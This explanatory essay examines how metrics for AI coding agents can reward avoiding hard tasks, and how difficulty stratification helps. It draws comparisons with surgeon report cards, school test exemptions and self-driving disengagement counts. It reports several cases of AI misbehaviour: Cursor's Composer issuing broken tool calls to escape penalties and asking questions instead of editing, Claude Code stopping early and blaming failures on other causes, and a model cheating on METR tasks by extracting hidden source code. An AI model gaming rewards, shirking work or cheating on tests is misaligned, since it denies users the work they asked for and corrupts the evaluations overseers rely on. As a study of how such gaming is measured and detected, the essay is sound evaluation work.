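Corrections may even be more common in sessions that go well. When Anthropic had Claude rate users' expertise, one signal was whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. Sessions with experts were more than twice as likely as sessions with novices to end in success backed by hard evidence. Experts also gave more precise instructions and asked for more useful checks, so the corrections may not have caused the success. But a manager who looked for users whose sessions had few corrections could easily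 choose novices.

Claude's own questions also make the count harder to interpret. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). In 12% of cases, it needed a password or other access, which is usually a good reason to stop.

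A question can save the user a correction later. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary. If a metric counts the user's redirects but not their answers to questions, an agent can improve its score by asking about decisions it could have made itself.

### When users don't step in

Sessions can also go wrong without a redirect. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford University studied 249,834 conversations from April and May 2026, using a tool that gave them summary data without revealing individual chats. The conversations came from Claude's consumer chat service, not Claude Code, so the rates may differ for coding agents.

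The researchers' classifier found *friction*, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of conversations. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of those conversations. In the other 21.3%, or about one in ten of all conversations, they responded passively. Some dropped the subject, while others sent a vague complaint and left the model to work out what was wrong. A vague complaint might still count as a redirect, but a change of subject probably wouldn't.

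These figures omit two kinds of silent failure. The study counts a restart only if it happens within the same chat, so it misses users who leave and try again in a new one. It also can't detect friction when a user accepts a wrong answer without noticing the mistake.

Counting redirects against an agent can also penalize it for problems it didn't cause. Shao and colleagues attributed 19.4% of friction to the user alone, mostly because the request was too vague, and 38.6% to the model alone. They attributed the remaining 42.0% to both, typically when the model misread an unclear request.

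Users often helped by stepping in. When they repaired a misunderstanding directly, 61.8% of the conversations had a productive outcome, such as a clearer request or a better result. When they challenged the model's reasoning, 81.5% did. A metric that only rewards fewer redirects would count those exchanges as failures.

The exact percentages depend on a lightly tested classifier. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 10 sample conversations for each feature they wanted to measure. They agreed with the classifier 56% of the time at first, then revised its instructions until agreement reached 100% on the same samples. That doesn't establish how accurate the classifier was on new conversations.

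### One developer's complaint about Claude Code

One developer's logs show that two measures of user involvement can move in opposite directions. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), which Claude wrote from the developer's data, analyzes 234,760 actions by Claude Code between 30 January and 1 April 2026.

After 8 March, the share of prompts with signs of frustration rose from 5.8% to 9.8%. Interruptions per 1,000 actions rose from 0.9 in early February to 11.4 in late March. Prompts per session fell by 22% after 8 March, from 35.9 to 27.9, so the agent seemed to need less direction on that measure.

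The fall in prompts per session may partly reflect a change in how the developer, benvanik, was working. benvanik sent almost the same number of prompts in February (5,608) and March (5,701), but had gone from running one to three sessions at a time to running five to ten or more. Spreading the same number of prompts over more sessions lowers the average even if the agent's behavior doesn't change.

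The evidence that Claude had begun to stop too soon comes from a script that searched Claude's closing messages for phrases such as "good stopping point" and made it continue when it found one. The script found 173 matches in the 17 days from 8 March and none before, but the developer built it in response to the problem, and the report doesn't establish that it was running earlier. Many matches also had little to do with quitting. The report lists 73 cases in which Claude blamed a failure on something other than its own changes, 40 in which it asked permission to continue, and only 18 of premature stopping. The report's categories add up to 149, not the stated total of 173.

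Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, confirmed that some users had received worse results and identified three causes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to reduce delays. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
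- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep messages short. It removed the instruction on 20 April after one test showed a 3% drop in performance.

The first change fits the timing of the complaint fairly well. The second could have affected only the last week of the developer's logs, and the third came after the logs ended. None of the three explains why Claude had already begun in mid-February to read fewer files before making edits. The post-mortem doesn't discuss premature stopping or attribute any of the problems to training on redirects or any other usage metric.

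The first change does show the risk of judging an agent by speed. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium reasoning gave slightly worse results with much shorter delays on most tasks. That seemed a reasonable trade, but users disagreed after trying it.

The episode also makes staff data weaker evidence about customers' results. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems through internal use or testing, and it has since promised to have more of its staff use the same version as the public. The success rate among staff could therefore have kept rising while some customers got worse results.

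### Acceptance rates in code completion

Code completion is an older and simpler feature than a coding agent. As a programmer types, the editor suggests the next piece of code, which the programmer can accept or ignore. The *acceptance rate* is the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, so it works like accuracy among attempted tasks. The editor can raise this rate by not showing uncertain suggestions.

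Suppose an editor has 100 chances to suggest something. Users would accept 90% of its suggestions in 20 of those cases, 50% in another 30 and 10% in the remaining 50.

| Suggestions the editor shows | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 38 | 38% |
| Those with at least a 25% chance of acceptance | 50 | 33 | 66% |
| Those with at least an 80% chance | 20 | 18 | 90% |

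Most programmers would probably welcome the first cut, which removes 45 unwanted suggestions and only five useful ones. The second removes 15 of each. The acceptance rate rises by at least 24 points with each cut.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor company Cursor trained its completion model, Tab, to decide when to make a suggestion. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. Under this reward, the model should show a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being accepted. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for a suggestion's length and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

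Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both models had the same number of chances to make suggestions, users accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Cursor therefore seems to have raised the rate without reducing the total number of useful suggestions.

The result also does not require better predictions of what to write. If the old model had withheld 21% of its suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, its acceptance rate would have risen by 27%. Nearly all the gain could therefore have come from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected. If the new model had made half as many suggestions as the old one, with the same 28% rise in the acceptance rate, users would have accepted 36% fewer suggestions, and the acceptance rate alone would not have shown the drop.

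A completion tool can also raise its acceptance rate by sticking to easy suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how often Copilot shows a suggestion and how many of the accepted characters remain in the code.

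Rewarding more substantial suggestions can also cause problems. An early version of the model GitHub trained by reinforcement learning wrote overly long completions padded with comments, so the company added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

### A deployed agent that learned to avoid risky work

A programmer loses a few seconds of typing when a completion is withheld, but can lose much more when an agent avoids a task. Cursor found that its coding agent, Composer, had learned to avoid tasks because of the reward it received in training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains the agent on the reactions of real users. Cursor releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it, then releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

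The first problem arose because Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, meaning a badly formed request to do something like read a file or run a command. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it received no negative reward for failing them.

This can happen even if the model doesn't understand how Cursor processes its data. Training makes penalised responses less likely. Most proper attempts at a hard task fail and are penalised, so they become rarer, while broken calls are never penalised and can make up a growing share of the responses. Jackson and colleagues don't spell out this mechanism, but it would produce the behaviour they describe. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

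The second problem was that Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the code it edited, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but under this reward the incentive to avoid editing persisted however little it edited. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward, which stabilised the behaviour.

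Composer is much more relevant to the concern about agent metrics than the small models trained on logic puzzles, because it was a deployed agent working for real users and its developers traced the avoidance to specific features of the reward. But the evidence is a short account by the company, which doesn't include how many tasks were affected or how many of them Composer could have completed. Composer may also have been right to avoid some of the risky edits. The reward wasn't a simple redirect count, so we can't infer from this case how strongly that metric alone would encourage an agent to avoid work.

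Jackson and colleagues also report an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to comparable groups of users at the same time. Training on user responses increased the measure of edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut delays by 10.3%. Because the two groups have similar users and tasks, a change in workload is unlikely to explain these results. But the trained agent could still be avoiding risky edits. If the first measure is the share of edits that survive, this could improve all three results while users get less of the code they wanted. The published results don't include how often each version edited code.

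## What happened when surgeons, schools and self-driving firms were scored this way

Apart from Cursor's short account of Composer, there is little direct evidence that deployed agents have learned to avoid hard work because of a metric. Researchers have studied the same incentive in people for much longer. State governments have scored heart surgeons, schools and companies that test self-driving cars on cases they could partly select. Surgeons choose whom to operate on, schools influence which pupils' results count, and the companies choose which roads to test on.

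### Report cards for heart surgeons

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass surgery, which routes blood around a blocked heart artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both that November. A survival rate is like an AI agent's accuracy on the tasks it attempts, because it leaves out patients whom surgeons turn away.

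In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested whether the report cards changed who got the operation. They used 1987–1994 records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and measured how ill patients were by hospital spending on them in the previous year. They compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states, a method called difference-in-differences.

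As a check, they also followed patients admitted with a heart attack. Hospitals can't easily choose these patients because a heart attack is an emergency, whereas surgeons usually plan a bypass in advance. The table shows how average spending in the year before treatment changed between 1990 and 1994.

| | Heart-attack patients | Bypass patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | +8.5% | −7.0% |
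| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | +8.6% | −1.6% |
| All states without these report cards | +9.4% | +0.1% |

By this measure, heart-attack patients became sicker at about the same pace everywhere, but bypass patients became healthier in the two states with report cards. Dranove and colleagues estimated that bypass patients' illness fell by 3.7% to 5.3%, after accounting for lasting differences between states and for the type of hospital.

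Much of the shift came from operating on more of the healthier patients. Heart-attack patients became 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a bypass within a year, from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among those who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, the rate stayed roughly flat, except when the researchers used the three neighbouring states as the comparison. In that case it clearly fell, by about 1 percentage point.

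Surgeons may still have passed over the worst cases within that sicker group. Among patients in the group who had a bypass, previous spending rose by 5.8% in New York and Pennsylvania, compared with 13.9% in other states.

The published measure improved, but results across all heart-attack patients did not. Deaths within a year of a bypass fell by about 1 percentage point. Among all heart-attack patients, with or without surgery, deaths may have risen by about half a point, but this estimate is only marginally significant. Patients who had been in hospital the year before did clearly worse, with readmissions for heart failure rising by about 2 points on a base of 9.4%.

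It isn't clear why the sicker patients did so much worse. They had fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery with a balloon, but the rate fell by only 1.5 to 1.7 points. Even if every missing angioplasty had led to a readmission, that wouldn't account for the whole rise in readmissions. Dranove and colleagues point to delays in treatment and other changes in care. Differences between the states that their method failed to remove could also have contributed.

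Other research on New York was more favourable. According to Dranove and colleagues, Hannan and colleagues (1994) and Peterson and colleagues (1998) credited the report cards with large improvements in the quality of care, and their results showed no sign that sicker bypass patients fared worse. Those studies covered only people who had the operation, so they couldn't show what happened to anyone who was refused it. When Dranove and colleagues restricted their own data in the same way, they found a similar fall in deaths, which they attribute to healthier patients. Better surgery could also explain part of the fall, since some poorly rated hospitals did change how they worked.

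Surveys of doctors conflict as well. In one, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients. Other surveys found little effect on doctors' decisions.

### Why risk adjustment fell short

Both states adjusted the death rates for how ill each surgeon's patients were, which should have removed the reason to avoid difficult cases. In a common form of *risk adjustment*, a statistical model uses recorded facts, such as age and other diseases, to predict each patient's chance of dying. Analysts then divide the surgeon's actual deaths by the predicted number. A surgeon whose patients die at the predicted rate scores 1, whether that rate is 2% or 6%.

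However, a surgeon can examine the patient, while the model uses only the database. Suppose the model gives every patient with diabetes and heart failure a 6% risk, but the true risk is 3% for the milder half and 9% for the severe half. A surgeon who accepts them all scores 1 on average, while an equally skilled surgeon who accepts only the milder cases scores 0.5 and looks twice as good.

Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even without such private information. If skill matters most in difficult operations, a weak surgeon who sticks to easy ones will get results close to a strong surgeon's. Luck also matters because the samples are small. A surgeon with 100 patients and three expected deaths has about an 8% chance of six or more through bad luck alone. One year like that could ruin a reputation, and an unusually good year might not repair it, so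 a cautious surgeon may avoid patients whose outcomes are hard to predict.

AI agents can also have private information about difficulty. An agent that has opened the files it must change has better evidence of a task's difficulty than someone who graded the task from its description. It could skip the hardest tasks in a group graded as equally difficult, which limits how well standardising results by difficulty can work. Weak agents can also look as good as strong ones by attempting only easy tasks. But training that maximises average reward has no counterpart to the surgeon's fear of a bad year, so noise in the results would not by itself favour avoiding hard tasks.

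Surgeons also knew about the report cards and could decide how to respond. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) draws on Dranove and colleagues and a paper by Chen and Meinecke to conclude that report cards affect patient selection only when they are public. By contrast, publishing an agent's score affects the agent only if developers use the score to train or select it, or include the score in its instructions.

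Turning a patient away can also help the patient if a better hospital takes over. In the two states, bypass patients at ordinary hospitals were much healthier than before, while those at teaching hospitals were about as ill as they had been, which suggests that some of the sicker patients moved to teaching hospitals. An agent could also help by passing a hard task to a stronger agent, but judging whether it did requires a record of whether anyone finished the task.

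California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness rather than by operation, so a hospital couldn't remove a heart-attack patient from its figures by declining to operate. Counting every task assigned to an AI agent works the same way. Dranove and colleagues found no robust sign that surgery shifted towards healthier patients in those states, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 points. But the comparison is weak evidence for the design, because California's reports began only in the last year of the data and both states used less detailed records that may have had little influence on hospitals.

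### Pupils whose scores didn't count

In the 1996–97 school year, Florida began evaluating schools by their pupils' results on a new state test. The evaluation left out pupils in most disability categories, including specific learning disabilities, so a school could raise its results by moving weak pupils into one of those categories.

In *Accountability, Ability and Disability* (2002), Figlio and Getzler followed pupils in six large Florida counties from 1991 to 1999. They compared each pupil's classification before and after testing began, so fixed differences between pupils couldn't explain the result. In their simplest model, the chance of being in a test-exempt category rose by 5.6 percentage points, a large increase given the average of 8.9%.

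That figure is too high an estimate of the effect because the rate had been rising for years before the test. After allowing for a steady trend, the increase is about 1 point for better-off pupils and nearly 5 points for pupils poor enough to qualify for free school lunches, who tend to score lower.

The effect looks smaller in the raw rates. The share of free-lunch pupils in exempt categories rose from 8.7% to 10.6% in the four years before testing. At that pace it would have reached about 12.0% by 1998–99. It reached 13.2%, only 1.2 points higher. The estimated size of the effect therefore depends heavily on the model.

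The timing is more persuasive. Fourth grade, when pupils are nine or ten, was the first year in which results counted for the school. After testing began, the share of low-income, non-exempt third-graders who entered an exempt category the following year rose from 3.3% to 3.8%. Figlio and Getzler found no significant change at the other elementary grades they examined, or among better-off pupils.

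*Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement* (Cohen, 2007) describes a 1996 Chicago policy that excluded the scores of pupils in special education, so some schools could avoid sanctions by placing more pupils there. In a separate study cited by Figlio and Getzler, Jacob (2002) found that low achievers in struggling Chicago schools were the most likely to be placed in special education.

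Cursor originally left Composer's invalid tool calls out of training, so they worked much like an exempt category in school scoring. School staff have to notice such a loophole and decide to use it for each pupil, which probably limits how far they go. An agent can find it by trial and error during training, and making a broken call has almost no downside for the agent.

Counting the excluded pupils doesn't fully solve the problem. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required schools to include pupils with disabilities and to meet a separate target for them. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would have a reason to add stronger pupils to this group, such as high achievers with mild dyslexia. A developer who had to report success on hard tasks could similarly label some easy tasks as hard.

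### Counting takeovers in self-driving cars

California's disengagement reports are the closest parallel to a redirect count. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a *disengagement* as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required someone, usually the test driver, to take over. Miles per disengagement is the number of miles a firm drove divided by its disengagements, and a higher number looks better.

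A firm's average miles per disengagement depends on where its cars drive. Suppose two firms have identical cars that average one disengagement every 10,000 miles on highways and every 500 miles in cities. If one firm does 90% of its driving on highways and the other does 90% in cities, the first will average about 3,400 miles per disengagement and the second about 550.

A firm's average distance between takeovers also depends on which takeovers it counts. A test driver who brakes for a cyclist may never find out whether the car would have stopped by itself. If the city firm decides that only one in five of its takeovers was needed for safety, its average rises from 550 miles to nearly 2,800. It could also raise the average by telling its drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would be dangerous.

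Even California's Department of Motor Vehicles has described the rule in different ways. The *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new regulations describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, but the old regulation covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety.

The DMV's new regulations, announced on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, no longer require disengagement reports. The DMV accepted the industry's argument that drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons that don't indicate a failure. The argument is sound, though the companies had an obvious interest in dropping a number that could embarrass them.

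Firms must now report every month on takeovers made in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the car from driving itself reliably. For cars without a test driver, they must report *immobilizations*, when a car gets stuck. They must also report miles driven. These requirements take effect after a 120-day transition period.

Each time a driverless car stops and waits for help, the immobilization report adds it to the firm's total, which a redirect count does not do. The equivalent for agents would be to log every abstention and early failure, whether or not the user responds.

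A firm's choice of roads still affects its failure rate under the new reports. Firms must give the location and cause of each system failure, but the DMV describes the mileage report as a total for each type of permit. Without mileage by type of road, an analyst could count the failures in cities but couldn't calculate the failure rate per city mile. The DMV already uses criteria such as road type, speed, climate and signs to compare driving conditions when it judges tests done in other states.

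Users of an AI agent decide when to step in, as test drivers do. But a self-driving firm employs its test drivers and picks their routes, while the developer of a commercial agent usually doesn't control the users or the tasks they assign. Anthropic's data on its own staff are closer to the self-driving case. An agent can also refuse a hard task after receiving it, which leaves evidence in a complete log of assigned tasks, whereas a firm that never sends its cars into the city has no record of the takeovers it avoided.

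## Separating results by task difficulty

An analyst could compare self-driving firms more fairly if each firm reported its city and highway miles separately. *Stratification* does the same for AI agents by sorting tasks into groups of similar difficulty, called strata, and reporting the results for each one. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to grade the tasks by difficulty in a way that the agent's own behaviour can't influence.

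### The procedure

1. Grade each task before the agent starts, using only the request and the files or records that come with it.
2. Fix the boundaries between strata, so that nobody can move a task after seeing how it went.
3. Count every assigned task in its stratum, including those the agent declined and those where the software crashed.
4. Report the rates of success, abstention and early failure in each stratum, with a confidence interval for each.
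5. Average the success rates using a fixed mix of tasks.

The last step is to calculate the standardised success rate, which is the sum of *w*ₖ*s*ₖ over all strata. Here *w*ₖ is stratum *k*'s share of the fixed mix, and *s*ₖ is the agent's success rate on tasks in that stratum.

### A rising score that hides a fall

Suppose the old release of an agent gets 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. Users then shift towards easier work, and the new release gets 160 easy tasks and 40 hard ones.

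| Release and stratum | Assigned | Successes | Abstentions | Early failures | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, easy | 100 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Old, hard | 100 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| New, easy | 160 | 144 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| New, hard | 40 | 8 | 18 | 6 | 8 |

Both releases solve 90% of the easy tasks, but success on hard tasks falls from 40% to 20%. Even so, success per assigned task rises from 65% to 76%, and accuracy among attempted tasks rises from 67% to 84%. On the old half-and-half mix, the new release would score 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%, ten points lower than the old one. On the new mix, the old release would have scored 80%.

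The other columns show that the new release failed by stopping without a result on 24 of its 40 hard tasks, or 60%, while the old release did so on 10%.

The size of the fall is uncertain because there are so few hard tasks. The 95% interval for success on hard tasks runs from about 10% to 35% for the new release and from 31% to 50% for the old one. The difference of 20 points has an interval of roughly 4 to 36 points, so success probably fell. If the new release had solved two of only ten hard tasks, the interval for the difference would have included zero. These calculations treat the tasks as independent, and the estimates would be less certain if many tasks came from the same project.

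The mix affects the size of the gap. Since the two releases tie on easy tasks, the old one leads under any mix that includes hard tasks. If the new release solved 98% of easy tasks instead, the old one would lead only when hard tasks made up more than about 29% of the mix. An evaluator would then have to decide which mix to use. A company could use its workload from before the release, which the new agent can't have influenced.

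*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests spreading the weight evenly over the whole range of difficulty when nobody knows the right mix of tasks. It proves that this is the safest choice if the evaluator knows nothing about where two models differ, because any other weighting could understate a difference that lies mainly among the tasks with the least weight. Existing benchmarks often spread their tasks quite unevenly. In 10 of the 25 examined in the paper, tasks would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread.

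### Simpson's paradox

The two releases are an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association between two variables appears, disappears or reverses when the population is divided into groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the name to a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and George Yule had described the effect about half a century earlier. The formal definition allows ties in some groups, so it covers a release that does as well as the other on easy tasks, worse on hard ones and better overall.

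The reversal is possible because an overall success rate is a weighted average, and the two releases have different weights. Hard tasks count for half of the old release's score but only a fifth of the new one's. Using the same weights for both releases prevents the reversal, because the new one could then score higher overall only by doing better on at least one difficulty level.

Early Covid-19 data contained the same kind of reversal. The share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

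The encyclopedia cites simulations suggesting that reversals occur in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables. But an agent's workload isn't random. If the agent starts failing at hard tasks, users may stop assigning them, so the same change that lowers its success on hard tasks can also shift the mix towards easy ones. Reversals could be much more common under those conditions.

### Where difficulty grades come from

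Human completion time is the easiest measure of difficulty to interpret, and it doesn't depend on how any AI system behaves. But it is expensive to collect and imprecise. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, pays skilled professionals to complete timed tasks. Based on this data, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates made without a timing are within a factor of four.

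The time a task takes also depends on who does it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as its maintainers did.

Tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Over most of the range, tasks that took people longer were also harder for the models, but difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A boundary at ten minutes would therefore put tasks that agents find about equally hard into different groups.

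Expert ratings take less work to collect because nobody has to do the task. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, comes with ratings in four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Bands this wide may be good enough for stratification, which only requires rough sorting. But the ratings can be biased. Kwa and colleagues found that the raters underestimated how long contractors would need for the easiest repairs.

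An evaluator can also rate a task's difficulty by how often other agents fail it. This takes little work if the results already exist, but Sun and colleagues point out that the failure rate depends on which agents tried the task. A task that 80% of weak agents fail may be easier than one that 50% of strong agents fail.

*Item response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. In its simplest form, the probability that an agent completes a task is

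P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*)),

where θ is the agent's ability and *b* is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. Software searches for the values of θ and *b* that best fit the recorded results.

A common extension multiplies θ − *b* by a number for each task that reflects how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) used this version and found that difficulty estimated from models' results closely tracked the logarithm of human completion time, with an R² of 0.81. Tasks took people about 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty. This close fit over the whole range is compatible with the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found within it.

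Item response theory gives unreliable difficulty estimates for tasks that no model solves, and Liu, Gala and colleagues left such tasks out when they analysed a cybersecurity benchmark. An evaluator looking for agents that give up should keep them, perhaps in a separate stratum. Estimates can also be imprecise at the top of the difficulty scale. In *CWE-bench* (2026), the fitted model predicted that the strongest agent would fail more than half the time on 66 of the 250 security tasks, with an interval of 48 to 78.

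*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that fitted difficulty can also reflect whether a task is feasible, how strict its grader is, and noise. Giving up could distort it too. If the agents used to estimate difficulty often quit a certain kind of task, the method will rate that kind as difficult, and a new agent that also quits will appear to be failing on tasks that are hard for every agent. The difficulty ratings should not use results from the agent under test or from earlier versions of it, since those may tend to quit the same tasks.

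Outsiders often can't use results from other agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that many major agent benchmarks don't publish results for individual tasks.

### Grades taken from the agent's own transcript

If a task's difficulty is graded by how much work the agent did, as measured by the steps, time and changed files in the log, a hard task that the agent abandons after two steps will look easy.

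Suppose an agent gets 100 easy tasks, which all take fewer than 20 steps, and 100 hard ones, which all take more than 20 if the agent doesn't quit. It solves 90 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones, and quits the other 80 hard tasks after two steps. If every task is correctly graded as easy or hard, the agent's success rate is 90% on easy tasks and 20% on hard ones, which gives a standardised rate of 55% on an even mix.

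Now suppose an analyst classifies every task of more than 20 steps as hard. Only the 20 difficult tasks that the agent solved meet this definition, so it appears to succeed on 100% of hard tasks. The 80 it abandoned join the easy stratum, where the success rate falls to 90 out of 180, or 50%. The standardised rate is now 75%, although the agent hasn't completed any more tasks. Someone who looked only at these figures would conclude that the agent was excellent at hard tasks and much worse at easy ones.

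The error comes from grouping tasks by something the agent affects. The length of a run depends partly on what the agent does. Grouping by difficulty helps because a task's difficulty exists before the agent acts. Anthropic's four tiers would have the same weakness as run length if its classifier reads whole sessions.

An analyst could use the size of the final solution as a further check, but only for tasks that somebody eventually finished. The tasks that nobody finished probably include many of the hardest.

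### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the *50% time horizon*, uses a curve instead of separate difficulty groups. It is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time.

The tasks vary widely in difficulty. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and one of the longest tasks, speeding up software that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, or to an estimate if it has no valid timing. The agent attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.

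METR fits a logistic curve to these results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The formula resembles the one from item response theory, but it uses log₂ *t* as the difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from agents' results.

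METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope, β, of roughly 0.6 for METR's original tasks. With that slope, an agent with a two-hour horizon would complete about 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, would be about 24 minutes.

This design prevents the error with transcripts. The human time doesn't change when an agent abandons a task, and an abandoned attempt counts as a failure, so an agent that quits long tasks will usually have a shorter horizon.

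The human times leave out people who failed or gave up. In the original study, only 286 of 558 timed attempts on the longer sets of tasks succeeded. If slower workers were more likely to drop out, the remaining times would make some hard tasks look shorter than they are.

The shape of the curve can also lengthen the 50% horizon of an agent that gives up on a few trivial tasks. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make its slope gentler, which also raises its predictions for long tasks. The 80% horizon would reveal the problem, since it nearly doubled to over two hours when METR replaced the failures.

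A time horizon can also hide a sudden drop in success. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that take one to two hours and on none that take two to four hours. Its time horizon was 59 minutes, which is below both ranges. A table of success rates by task length would show the drop and help an evaluator choose which logs to check for early stops.

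If a benchmark publishes only an overall score, METR can't estimate both *h* and β, so it assumes the average slope. Two agents with the same overall score would then get the same horizon, even if one solves every short task and quits every long one while the other's success declines gradually as tasks get longer.

### How excluded runs change the estimate

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, its estimate depended mainly on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

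| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative about the model.

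Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated can raise its score a lot. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at hard tasks. It solves 6 honestly, fails 4 honestly and cheats on 10. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating runs count as failures, 60% if the evaluator discards them and 80% if they count as successes. The 60% figure is correct only if the agent would have solved the tasks it cheated on as often as the others. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, the true rate would be closer to 30%.

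Discarding refusals would have the same effect, since it turns success per assigned task into accuracy among attempted tasks. Stratification therefore doesn't protect a score from exclusions. Evaluators should publish the number of excluded runs in each stratum and the success rate with those runs counted as failures.

Counting every excluded run as a failure also has a drawback, because it can understate an agent's ability if the agent would have completed some of the tasks honestly or if a software fault ended the runs. The count is still an accurate record of how many assigned tasks the agent properly completed.

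### Too few hard tasks

Hard tasks are expensive to write and to time, so most tests have few of them. METR's set contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had completed only five of these while being timed. Five of the set's 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states in a chart note that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

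An agent that solves two out of five tasks has a success rate of 40%, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 77%. Running the same five tasks repeatedly would measure its performance on those tasks more precisely, but would add little information about other tasks of similar length. METR's intervals account for this variation between tasks by resampling groups of related tasks, then individual tasks, then attempts.

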